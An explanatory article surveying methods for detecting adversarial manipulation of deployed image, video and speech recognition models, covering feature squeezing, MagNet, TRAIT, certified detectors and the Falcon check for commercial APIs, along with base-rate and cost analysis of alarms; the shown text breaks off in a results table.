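# Detecting manipulated inputs in deployed image, video and speech recognition systems

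## Manipulated inputs, attack detectors and where they sit

Deep neural networks are computer models that learn a task from large numbers of examples. Cars, phones, security cameras and hospital software use them to name objects in photographs, follow people in video and turn speech into text. An attacker can try to cause a wrong result by altering the network's input, for instance with a sticker on a road sign or faint noise in a sound file. An attack detector is a component that tries to detect such manipulated inputs and then raises an alert or triggers a correction. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this kind of attack evasion and counts it among the main attacks on machine learning, along with attacks that corrupt training data and attacks on privacy. The current edition of its taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (March 2025).

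### From sensor to action

When a car approaches a stop sign, light from the sign reaches the car's camera, whose sensor turns it into a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Preprocessing crops and resizes the grid and rescales its values. The recognition model, the deep network that does the system's main task, then returns a probability for every possible label, such as 0.90 for "stop". Tracking logic compares the model's outputs over several frames so that one odd reading has little effect, and decision logic turns the resulting label into an action, in this case braking. A voice assistant follows the same steps, starting with a microphone and ending with a command.

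An attacker can manipulate the scene before the sensor records it. An attacker with access to the file or the software can instead change the digital signal on its way to the recognition model, or replace it with another. Each route has its own typical attacks.

The one that researchers have studied most is the adversarial example. Write x for the original input, d for a change to it and f for the recognition model's answer. Then x + d is an adversarial example if

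f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with d small.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) defines a change as "small" if some distance between x and x + d is below a limit ε. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L0 distance is the number of values changed. A common limit is an L∞ distance of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps on its scale from 0 to 255. In the sample images in *From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), changes of 8/255 and 16/255 can't be seen, but changes of 32/255 can. An attack is targeted if it must make the model give one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

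Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, add the condition that the input must not occur naturally. Every recognition model makes some mistakes on genuine images, and a component that flagged all of those mistakes would be an error detector rather than an attack detector.

An adversarial patch changes only one region of an image, but the change there can be large. For example, a visible printed pattern on a stop sign can make the model classify it as a speed limit sign. In an over-the-air audio attack, a loudspeaker plays the manipulated sound and the device's microphone picks it up. A song can carry a command that a smart speaker carries out but the people in the room do not notice. In a presentation attack, the attacker impersonates someone in front of the sensor, for example by holding a photo of the account holder up to a phone. An injection attack feeds false data into the pipeline after the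 sensor. For example, an attacker can send a prepared video to an identity-check app through a virtual camera, a program that the app treats as a webcam.

In the last two cases the recognition model may make no mistake. It matches the face in the photo to the right person, but that person is not present. A detector that looks for odd behaviour in the model may therefore find little.

### Places for an attack detector

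In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) describe a general approach in which engineers list the points where data could go wrong (inputs, intermediate results and outputs), attach monitors to those that a realistic threat could affect, and connect each monitor to an alert or a fall-back. Their example is a heart-diagnosis assistant with an attack detector on the ultrasound and ECG feeds, ahead of the main model. They did not build or test this example.

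A check at capture tests whether a live scene is in front of the sensor and whether the signal really comes from that sensor. This is the natural place to catch a substituted signal, since everything downstream handles only numbers. A detector on the raw input needs no access to the recognition model, which suits a customer who rents recognition as a service. A detector inside the model reads the model's activations, the numbers that its hidden layers pass along, so it needs the model owner's cooperation. Checking the output takes the least computation, and an unusually low top probability is suspicious. But such scores can miss manipulated inputs that receive a confident wrong answer, as *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) points out.

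Other detectors examine more than one input. In video, a label that changes between neighbouring frames is a possible sign of manipulation. On an online service, the sign may be a run of similar queries, because an attacker often needs many attempts. Xu and colleagues argue that an operator who detects failed attempts can block the client before one succeeds. Their detector flagged 20 to 25% of failed attempts and 4 to 8% of genuine images. A detector can also monitor the hardware, for example by measuring the power a processor draws while the model runs.

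### Comparing answers before and after a transformation

Most designs reduce an input to a single score and compare it with a threshold. They differ in where the score comes from. The basic ideas originated in methods from 2017, which now matter more for that history than as products anyone should install.

Feature squeezing, a method from Xu and colleagues, runs the recognition model on both the input image and a coarsened copy. Coarsening disrupts many adversarial changes, but an object such as a stop sign stays recognisable after some blurring. The detector can coarsen the image by cutting the number of levels per colour from 256 to 32, or even to 2, or by median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. It then adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities the model gives each label in the two runs. The sum ranges from 0, when the probabilities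 are identical, to 2, when the model is fully confident in a different label each time. If there are several coarsened copies, the detector uses the largest sum.

Invented numbers show the arithmetic. The model here knows three labels (stop, speed limit, other), and the threshold is 0.60.

| Input | Before smoothing | After smoothing | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, clean sign | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10 | passes, rightly |
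| Genuine, dirty sign | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.70 | flagged, wrongly |
| Manipulated, fragile change | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 1.30 | flagged, rightly |
| Manipulated, sturdy change | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 0.40 | passes, wrongly |

The true positive rate is the share of manipulated inputs that the detector flags, here one of two. The false positive rate is the share of genuine inputs that it wrongly flags, also one of two. Lowering the threshold can catch more manipulated inputs, but it can also flag more genuine ones. At 0.30 the detector catches both manipulated signs and still flags the dirty one. At 1.00 it doesn't flag the dirty sign, but it catches only the fragile attack.

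The AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positive rate against false positive rate, is a common summary of performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random manipulated input scores higher than a random genuine one. In the table, the manipulated input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since the AUC also averages over thresholds that no operator would accept, the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate is usually more informative. Neither figure measures the share of alarms that are real, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are manipulated.

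Xu and colleagues set their detection threshold using only genuine images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. They then tested the detector on three standard datasets against eleven attacks that were designed without regard to it. The best combinations flagged 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST (handwritten digits), 85% on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures in ten classes) and 86% on ImageNet (larger photographs). False positive rates were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3% respectively, the last well over the 5% target. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of successful examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an early one-step attack, perhaps because FGSM makes larger changes than squeezing can undo.

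A stricter threshold makes a detector miss many more attacks. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, the true positive rate fell from 85% to 62%.

### Reconstruction error

They needed that stricter setting for a fair comparison with MagNet, the method of Meng and Chen, which starts from a model of normal data. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. After training on genuine images only, it rebuilds similar images well and unusual ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error, the distance between the input x and the rebuilt version ae(x):

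E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖.

The operator decides what false positive rate the system can bear, and a set of genuine images then fixes the threshold.

Slight manipulations may leave this error small, so MagNet also has a check similar to feature squeezing. It runs the recognition model on x and on ae(x) and measures how far the two lists of probabilities diverge. MagNet flags an input if any one check raises an alarm. It passes the other inputs to the recognition model in their rebuilt form, which may remove what remains of an attack.

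Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing at equal false positive rates. On handwritten digits, MagNet flagged 92% of attempted attacks and feature squeezing flagged 69%. On CIFAR-10 colour pictures, MagNet flagged 50% and feature squeezing flagged 61%. Success on digits evidently carries over poorly to colour pictures, where neither method is close to reliable when false alarms must stay near 1%.

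### Internal activations and training on attacks

A third source of scores is the recognition model's internal activations. The engineer runs many genuine images through the model, records the activations in one or more layers and summarises them for each label, for instance by a typical value and spread. For a new input, the detector measures how far the activations lie from the summary for the label the model assigned. An image classified as a stop sign gets a high score if its activations are ones that stop signs rarely produce. Variants count unusually active units or estimate how densely genuine examples cluster around the new input. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) reviews several of these methods but reports neither a true nor a false positive rate for its own detector, so it adds no evidence on how well the approach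 works.

A detector can also be a classifier trained on labelled examples to separate generated attacks from genuine inputs. Meng and Chen report that an early detector of this type flagged many genuine images when trained on slight changes, and could not detect slight changes when trained on strong ones. It also did badly on attacks produced by methods not included in its training set.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far try to fix this in a recent version. They copy the recognition model and train only the copy, the verifier, on adversarial examples that they compute afresh during training to mislead both networks at once. In use, the original model predicts a label, and the score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for that label. Each label has its own threshold, which about 5% of genuine inputs exceed.

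### The informed attacker

The high detection rates above come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. In an adaptive attack, an informed attacker uses knowledge of how the detector works to look for an input that makes the recognition model err and also scores below the detector's threshold.

Meng and Chen found that MagNet's performance "degraded sharply" when the attacker knew its parameters. They responded by training many autoencoders and picking one at random for each input. Against one strong attack, this raised the share of inputs that the system handled correctly from 0 to 80%, provided that the attacker could not predict the choice. Feature squeezing resisted informed attack better, but the evidence is thinner because Xu and colleagues tried such an attack only on handwritten digits. The attack succeeded in 68% of cases when it could change the image without limit,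 often beyond recognition, and in 1% when it could change each pixel by no more than 0.3 of the brightness range. Randomising the squeezer cut the 68% to 17%, but an attacker who planned for the randomness succeeded in 47% of cases.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) also gives a general reason for doubt, by proving that a detector that works against attacks of size ε can be turned into a classifier that resists attacks of size ε/2. Suppose a system accepts genuine inputs with the right label, and never accepts a wrongly labelled input within distance ε of a genuine one. If an attacker shifts a genuine input by up to ε/2, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the shifted input for a point that the system accepts. At least one such point exists, because the genuine input is within range. Any point it finds lies within ε of the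 genuine input, so its label must be right. The search would take far too long to run, but the proof provides a sanity check on detectors' claimed results, because progress on robust classification has been slow. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

In recent tests, Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed attacks directly at their own verifier, with changes of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, it reached an AUC of 79% and flagged 39% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate, or 22% at a 1% rate. It still did better than four simpler detectors attacked the same way. Against an attack that limits the L2 distance instead, a type absent from its training, it flagged 2.7%, fewer than random selection would have. On STL-10, a set of somewhat larger pictures, it flagged 62% of the same type of attack, so robustness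 in one setting is a poor guide to robustness in another. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors between networks, also notes that informed attackers can often bypass detectors that look reliable against uninformed ones.

### One method for images, video and sound

Some of these ideas may also apply to other types of data. Xu and colleagues suggest that lowering the sampling rate of audio could serve the same purpose as reducing the number of colour levels in images. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues list one frequency-based detector under both images and audio in their table of monitors by data type. They ran no tests of their own, and they warn that other researchers dispute the accuracy claimed for many attack detectors.

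Gao and colleagues make the boldest claim of generality for their detector, TRAIT, which uses what they call temporal imprints. Engineers normally discard the partly trained versions of a model, but TRAIT keeps them, about a hundred in the main experiments, and runs each new input through all of them. For each version, it computes a loss, a number that measures how far that version's answer differs from the final model's. These losses form a curve over the course of training. A small network removes noise from the curve, a Fourier transform turns it into a frequency spectrum, and another model, trained only on genuine inputs, checks whether the spectrum looks normal. The method needs nothing specific to images, because every model trained this way has a loss.

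Gao and colleagues tested the detector on photographs, spoken digits, full speech recognition, film reviews, temperature series and age estimation from faces. They claim over 97% detection in every scenario at a 1% false positive rate, but their tables show 96.4% for one of the stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, 95.7% for a recent attack on speech recognition and 95.5% for one on temperature forecasts. These rates would still be excellent if they held against informed attackers.

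That part of the evidence is thin. The main test used FGSM, the one-step method, on CIFAR-10 with a single network. The attacker had all the saved versions and tried to make the manipulated input's curve match that of the original. Only 3.3% of attempts then misled the recognition model, and TRAIT caught up to 95% of those at a false positive rate of 2.4%. The low success rate may reflect a strong detector or a weak attack. One step leaves little room for a search, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave most of their informed attacks 80 steps. The attack also targeted the raw curve, not the final score that decides the verdict.

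The same method can work for images and sound, at least against attackers who don't know about it. But each recognition model needs its own saved versions and calibration, and every input has to pass through all of those versions. Keeping only the first ten reduces storage by about 90% and lowers detection to 95 or 96% on the two attacks that Gao and colleagues tried. They did not test video, patches, presentation attacks or injected recordings. An unaltered recording of a real face would probably produce a normal curve and go undetected.

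## What an alarm is worth and what can follow it

When a detector raises an alarm, the operator needs to know how likely it is that someone manipulated the input. A true positive rate of 80% means that the detector flags 80% of manipulated inputs, not that 80% of alarms are real. Where attacks are rare, most alarms come from genuine inputs.

### From detection rates to the value of an alarm

Write b for the base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. Real alarms then make up a share tb of all inputs, and false alarms make up f(1 − b). Bayes' rule divides the real alarms by all alarms to give p, the chance that a flagged input is manipulated:

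p = tb / (tb + f(1 − b)).

This example assumes a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and one attack in every 10,000 inputs. The attack rate is invented, but the detection rates are close to what feature squeezing achieved on CIFAR-10 against uninformed attackers. A million inputs contain 100 manipulated ones, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 genuine inputs, or 49,995. Only 80 of the 50,075 alarms are therefore real, which is about 0.16%, or one in 626.

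Even a perfect true positive rate would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.20%. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more, but it would have to fall to about 0.008% for half of all alarms to be real, and researchers usually allow 1 to 5%. The base rate matters just as much. If half of the inputs are manipulated, as in many laboratory tests, 94% of the same detector's alarms are real. Operators seldom know their base rate, and attackers can change it from one day to the next.

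### Several alarms in a row

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. A detector that checks every frame with a false positive rate of 5% would raise about 5,400 false alarms an hour with no attacker present.

An obvious remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If errors in neighbouring frames were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging three given frames would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the camera would produce about 13 false alarms an hour. Requiring five frames would cut that to about one every 30 hours.

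But neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so dirt on a sign that causes a false alarm in one frame is likely to cause another in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose that after a false alarm the detector flags the next frame with probability 0.9. The 5,400 flagged frames then form about 540 runs averaging ten frames each, and 81% of the runs last at least three frames. The camera still produces about 437 false alarms an hour if the system waits for three flagged frames in a row, and about 354 if it waits for five.

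Repeated alarms on successive frames add little evidence because they are not independent. Three independent alarms would raise the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 29%. If alarms instead persist from one frame to the next with probability 0.98 during an attack and 0.9 otherwise, two more flagged frames after the first raise the probability of an attack only from 0.16% to 0.19%. A different camera angle or another kind of sensor can give the operator more evidence than the next frame.

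### When to refuse a flagged input

Whether an alarm with a low p justifies a refusal depends on the costs. Suppose that accepting a manipulated input costs M, refusing a genuine one costs F, and right decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of accepting a flagged input is pM, and that of refusing it is (1 − p)F. Refusing is cheaper if

pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently M/F > (1 − p)/p.

With the numbers above, (1 − p)/p is 49,995/80, or about 625. The operator should refuse flagged inputs only if a miss costs more than 625 times as much as a false alarm. In an identity check, for example, a false alarm might cost €1 for a second check and a successful fraud €2,000. For every million applicants, acting on alarms then costs about €50,000 and prevents €160,000 of fraud. If a fraud costs only €500, acting on alarms prevents €40,000 and the operator loses money.

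The detector also makes no difference if a miss is more than about 47,500 times as harmful as a false alarm. An input that passes the detector still has about a 1 in 47,500 chance of being manipulated, so above that ratio the operator should refuse every input, flagged or not.

In a car, braking suddenly for no reason can be about as dangerous as missing a stop sign. M and F are then similar in size, and an alarm with a p of 0.16% doesn't justify braking.

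### Corrective actions and their failures

An operator can often do better by choosing a cheaper response than refusal.

| Corrective action | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the input | A task that can go without an answer | Genuine users lose the service |
| Ask for another input | Time, and a user or sensor that can supply one | A patch or a dirty lens is still there |
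| Use a second model or sensor | More hardware or computation, and a rule for disagreements | The same attack misleads both |
| Call a person | Staff who can respond in time | Reviewers fall behind or stop trusting alarms |
| Stop safely | A safe state within reach | Stopping causes an accident |
| Estimate the original label | Access to the recognition model | A false alarm turns a right label into a wrong one |

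How a system should respond to an alarm depends on the setting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, suggest human review for content moderation, a second factor for biometric login and a safe stop for a self-driving car. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, point out that a car that stops at every alarm may halt in moving traffic because someone altered a speed limit sign. If the car instead discards any sign that raises an alarm, it will not stop at a manipulated stop sign.

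Human review is also inefficient when attacks are rare, because most alarms are false. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each alarm, the camera with 5,400 false alarms an hour would keep 45 reviewers busy. In the example with a million inputs, the staff would spend 417 hours finding 80 attacks.

Some attackers may trigger alarms on purpose, because enough alarms could overload the reviewers, lock out genuine users, stop a vehicle or push the operator into raising the threshold. A test on malware detection suggests that this is feasible. Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues altered files until a deliberately weak malware detector gave a confident wrong answer (*Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics*, 2019). They got it to pass 524 malicious files and flag 512 harmless ones. Adding these to the 4,000 original test files raised the error rate from 21% to 38%. An operator should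 therefore choose a corrective action that it can sustain however often an attacker triggers it.

### Recovering the original label

Morimoto and colleagues want the car to read the manipulated stop sign correctly. Many attacks are designed to make the smallest change that works, so the adversarial example ends up just across the boundary between the right label and a wrong one. Their method, which needs no training, attacks the example again. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how each input value affects the output, to find a small change that lowers confidence in the current label, then pushes the input in that direction until the label changes. The new label is its estimate of the correct one.

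Tests of the correction covered three image datasets and seven untargeted attacks, with 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each combination. It recovered the right label in 91 to 100% of cases. The lowest rate came against LocalSearch, an attack that changes a few pixels and tends to produce inputs further from the decision boundary. All seven attacks ran at default settings, so none was designed to defeat the correction. An attacker who knew about the correction could look for an input deep inside the wrong label's region, where the nearest boundary may lead to another wrong label.

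False alarms are a bigger problem, because the method is designed to change the label of every input it receives, on the assumption that each one is an adversarial example. In the example with a million inputs, it could correct at most 80 labels. It would also change the labels of up to 49,995 genuine inputs, and most of those labels were presumably right. The method is useful only after a detector with very few false alarms, or when other evidence has already confirmed an attack.

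### Turbidity

Echauz and colleagues analysed the same danger for decisions with two possible answers, which can only be corrected by reversing them. They call an input "turbid" if the model gets it wrong and "clear" if the model gets it right. Successful adversarial examples and natural mistakes are therefore both turbid. They argue that detectors in typical experiments respond to difficulty, which all adversarial examples share and few ordinary inputs have, rather than to an attacker's intent.

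The simplest model by Echauz and colleagues has a score s spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the true class depends on s plus random noise. The best rule chooses the class by the sign of s and is right 93% of the time. They then add the best possible turbidity detector for conditions in which half of all inputs are turbid. It flags every score between about −2.6 and 2.6, and each flag reverses the decision.

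Reversing flagged decisions lowers accuracy under normal conditions from 93% to 79%. About 26% of inputs fall in the flagged range, and the original decision is right for about 76% of those. Reversal cuts that share to about 24%, a drop of 52 percentage points, so overall accuracy falls by 0.26 × 0.52, or about 14 points. In a test of telling handwritten ones from other digits, reversal raised the false positive rate almost tenfold.

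The same reversals can help during a sustained attack. If half of all inputs are turbid, the original rule is right only 50% of the time. Echauz and colleagues therefore recommend that operators monitor the distribution of scores, reverse decisions only in ranges where wrong answers have become more common than right ones, and restore the original rule when the attack ends. To do this reliably, operators need to learn the true labels soon afterwards, which in computer security can take from less than a second to several days.

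They conclude that protection against one-off adversarial examples is a "misguided design goal". Their analysis supports the narrower claim that an operator should not reverse decisions based on a detector that uses only the model's score. It doesn't cover refusals, which sometimes do little harm, or detectors that use other evidence, such as a sign that the video came from a virtual camera.

### Why better detectors are hard to build

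A detector with far fewer errors would ease all of these problems, but Tramèr's theorem, that a robust detector yields a classifier that resists changes half as large, gives a reason not to expect one soon. The key step of the proof is the triangle inequality. Write x for the genuine input, x̂ for the altered one, x′ for the accepted input whose label the classifier copies, and d for distance. Both x and x′ lie within ε/2 of x̂, so

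d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ lies in the range where the system never accepts a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2, a detector can reject any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. This detector resists changes of up to ε. Detection and classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two and the computing time.

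To check a published claim, Tramèr adds the detector's false positive rate, its miss rate and the recognition model's ordinary error rate, then subtracts the total from 100%. If the claim is true, the system handles at least that share of inputs correctly. For one CIFAR-10 detector the result was 75% for L2 changes of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier that is 75% accurate for changes of up to half that size, 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. For the detector with an 80% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate, used on a model with a 5% error rate, the result is 70%. If that held for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it would imply a classifier with 70% accuracy at 4/255, which passes the check because the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%. A true positive rate of 95% would imply 85% accuracy, which is above that best result and should make a reader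 suspicious.

The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors, because the search is so slow that a strong detector may not yield a practical classifier. Tramèr replies that a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, but this is evidence rather than proof. The argument also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they change, which violates the inequality, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It also doesn't apply to a photo held up to a phone, because that isn't a small change to a genuine input.

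Many published detectors have failed in practice, as the theory predicts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and other researchers later broke more. Tramèr's main explanation is that most designers tested their detectors against a few fixed attacks and concluded that the detectors would stop all attacks.

### Detectors with proofs

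A proof could end this cycle by covering every attack of a given kind, including attacks not yet invented. Zhang and colleagues offer one for changes with a limited L2 distance. It uses the margin, which is the gap between the model's two highest scores, and the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. A small manipulation can push an input only slightly past a decision boundary, so the margin for the wrong label must be small. A detector that flags every input with a margin of at most √2·L·ε therefore catches every change of size up to ε that turns a right label into a wrong one.

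The guarantee is complete only if L is known. On SortNet, a network built so that L is 1, the detector had these false positive rates on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change covered (L2) | Guaranteed true positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

These are very small changes. An L2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. Changing every value by 8 steps, the common limit in other tests, gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, which is larger than any in the table. The proof rules out misses within its range, but this guarantee comes with many false alarms. Even at a distance of 0.1, with one attack in 10,000 inputs, only about 0.1% of alarms would be real.

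For ordinary networks, L is usually unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each input. On ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 0.1, one version caught all the attacks in a standard test at a false positive rate of 3.6%. The proof covered 63% of those attacks, but an operator can't tell which alarms it covers because the condition depends on the original image. Informed attackers got past both the model and the detector in at most 2.8% of attempts on ImageNet and in none on CIFAR-10. However, at the largest changes tested on CIFAR-10, the detectors also flagged about 93% of genuine images. Speed is another obstacle, because the basic versions took 0.19 and 0.42 seconds per ImageNet photograph, while a camera recording 30 frames a second leaves about 0.03 seconds for each frame.

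In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) give a probabilistic guarantee for detecting attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount. Their detector uses secret bits to decide whether to round each pixel value up or down to a neighbouring prime number. It then compares the image's nearest neighbours in the model's activations with its nearest neighbours among the rounded images. Under stated assumptions, an attacked image has a high probability of producing a larger mismatch than a genuine one. The guaranteed difference in mismatch grows with the size of the change and can be zero for small changes. The theory covers only local neighbourhoods, but the working detector also uses global comparisons and a trained classifier.

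Attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits lowered detection from about 98%, the rate for a standard attack, to between 84 and 90%. These tests don't show what happens if the bits leak. Kaul and colleagues mainly report accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are real. Both depend on the proportion of attacks in the test set, so neither measures how often an alarm would be real where attacks are rare. The paper claims the first guarantees of when detection must succeed, but Tramèr had already discussed a 2021 detector with proofs.

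### The detector as one part of a system

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers demand too much of a single component. Tests usually give the attacker unlimited access to an isolated model, and researchers dismiss a defence that fails under those conditions as worthless. In a real system, an attacker must first gain access, study the model and try out inputs, and other defences can interrupt each step.

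Eykholt and colleagues give the example of a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse with full access to the detection model. Even the version with partial knowledge assumes that this person knows 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 entries, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. They argue that such an attack would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the model altogether.

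Their argument is weaker for attackers who can prepare elsewhere. For example, someone who develops a printed patch on a similar model may never send the real system a suspicious query. The argument also doesn't justify a high false positive rate, since other defences can reduce the share of a detector's alarms that are real. If access controls stop nine in ten attacks before they reach the detector, the base rate falls to 1 in 100,000 and the share of real alarms falls from 0.16% to 0.016%.

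Other parts of the system can also provide evidence about whether an input is manipulated. Suppose a client has sent a long run of nearly identical images, and the operator's records show that one in ten inputs from such clients is manipulated. With the same true and false positive rates as before, an alarm on that client's next image has a 64% chance of being correct.

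## An outside check for commercial image-recognition services

A hospital or bank that needs image recognition can buy it from a company such as Amazon, Google or Baidu. The customer sends each image to the company's API, an interface through which one program calls another, and receives labels with confidence scores, such as "soccer ball, 0.93". The recognition model stays on the company's computers. If someone gives the customer an adversarial example, the customer sees only a wrong label, perhaps with a high score.

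Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, propose that a third party check the images on the customer's behalf. Their attack detector, Falcon, is a research prototype that they tested on six commercial services.

### What restricted access rules out

Most of the detectors described so far need information that an API doesn't return, such as the model's activations or, for TRAIT, partly trained versions of the model. Other detectors train a second network to predict the output the first should give, which requires the original training data or at least the full list of labels. Providers have reason to withhold all of this because it would help a competitor copy the model.

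A third party can still change the image and compare the service's answers before and after. Feature squeezing, MagNet and randomised smoothing can all work this way. However, randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and needs about 1,000 queries per image, which took 700 seconds on Baidu's service.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Like the label correction by Morimoto and colleagues, Falcon relies on the fact that minimal attacks leave an image just across a decision boundary, where a little extra noise can push it across a boundary again and change its label. A genuine image usually lies further from any boundary and tolerates more noise. Shen and colleagues give the example of a soccer ball picture and a manipulated copy that the model labels as golf. The copy's label changed at a noise strength of 0.1, while the genuine picture kept its label up to about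 2.4, so noise of any strength between those values distinguishes the two.

The direction of the noise matters as well as the distance. If the boundary is roughly flat nearby, then

tolerated strength = distance to the boundary / movement towards it per unit of noise.

For example, a genuine image might lie at distance 2 from the decision boundary and a manipulated one at distance 0.2 (the numbers are invented). If each unit of noise moves both images 0.5 towards the boundary, the genuine image keeps its label up to a noise strength of 4 and the manipulated one up to 0.4, so noise of strength 1 changes only the manipulated image's label. But noise that hits the features the model relies on might move the genuine image by 5 per unit. The genuine image would then also keep its label only up to 0.4, and the test could not tell the two apart.

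Ordinary random noise carries this risk because it affects the whole image. In another soccer-ball example, it changed the label to "spotlight", while noise of the same strength that avoided the critical regions did not change the label.

Shen and colleagues also prove that a manipulated image will usually tolerate less noise than the genuine one, provided that the noise always pushes the manipulated image towards the boundary more than it pushes the genuine one. They estimate that 95 to 96% of manipulated images lie closer to a boundary than their originals. The proof doesn't show that Falcon's noise meets the condition, and the evidence for that is experimental. In a test with 3,000 images and four attacks, the genuine image always tolerated more of Falcon's noise than its manipulated copy did, which was not always the case with random noise.

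### Falcon's three steps

The first step determines where to add noise. One network compresses the image and another rebuilds it, much as MagNet's autoencoder does. Rebuilding loses fine detail, mostly at edges and in textures. Falcon uses the difference between the image and its rebuilt copy as the noise pattern. In a genuine image, this pattern largely avoids the regions that determine the label. In a manipulated image, it also includes part of the attacker's changes, so the noise is added to them too. Both networks are trained only on genuine images and need no access to the service.

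Unlike MagNet, Falcon doesn't pass the rebuilt image to the recognition model, because the model may still misclassify a rebuilt adversarial example, and a rebuilt genuine image may lack details needed for recognition.

In the second step, a small network takes the noise pattern as input and outputs the noise strength, σ. Its training loss has two parts: 1/σ, which favours strong noise, and 0.1 times the distance between the image before and after the noise, which favours weak noise. The loss does not depend on the service's labels. Distance is only a rough proxy for the risk of a false alarm, which helps to explain why Falcon makes mistakes even though a suitable strength seems to exist for nearly every image.

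In the third step, Falcon sends the original and the noisy copy to the service and compares the two lists of confidence scores, y₁ and y₂:

score = F + 1 − cos(y₁, y₂).

F is 1 if the top label changes and 0 if it doesn't. The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Falcon's default threshold is 0.5, so any change in the top label is enough to trigger an alarm.

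The four invented road signs from the table on feature squeezing would score 0.00 (clean sign), 1.21 (dirty sign), 1.63 (fragile attack) and 0.05 (sturdy attack). The dirty sign would still cause a false alarm, and the sturdy attack would still pass. Changing the formula alone therefore makes little difference, and any improvement has to come from noise that affects genuine and manipulated images differently.

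Shen and colleagues checked this by replacing parts of Falcon and testing it on ImageNet photographs against two strong attacks. The full version flagged 90% and 94% of the manipulated images at a false positive rate of 5%. With random noise in place of the tailored pattern, the rates dropped to 51% and 48%. With a fixed noise strength, they dropped only to 85% and 84% at the best setting. Where Falcon adds noise evidently matters more than how much it adds.

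### Results on six services

The laboratory tests used four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs with a thousand labels, a ten-label subset of those photographs, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Falcon flagged 85% to 99% of the images manipulated by ten attacks on a standard recognition network, with a false positive rate of 5%. It beat all seven other methods on every combination of attack and dataset.

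But in those tests, Shen and colleagues trained Falcon on images from the same source as the recognition model's training images, which a customer of a large commercial service would not have. When they trained Falcon on ten labels and tested it with models that could assign a thousand, it flagged 80 to 86% of the manipulated images.

The commercial test used 100 ImageNet photographs of things outside the thousand labels, attacked with four methods that work without access to the service's model. It covered services from Baidu, Tencent, Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure), Alibaba and Google. Only three of the rival detection methods could run under these conditions.

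| Method | Queries per image | Time per image on Baidu | True positive rate, six services | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 4 | 2.8 s | 6–48% | 5% |
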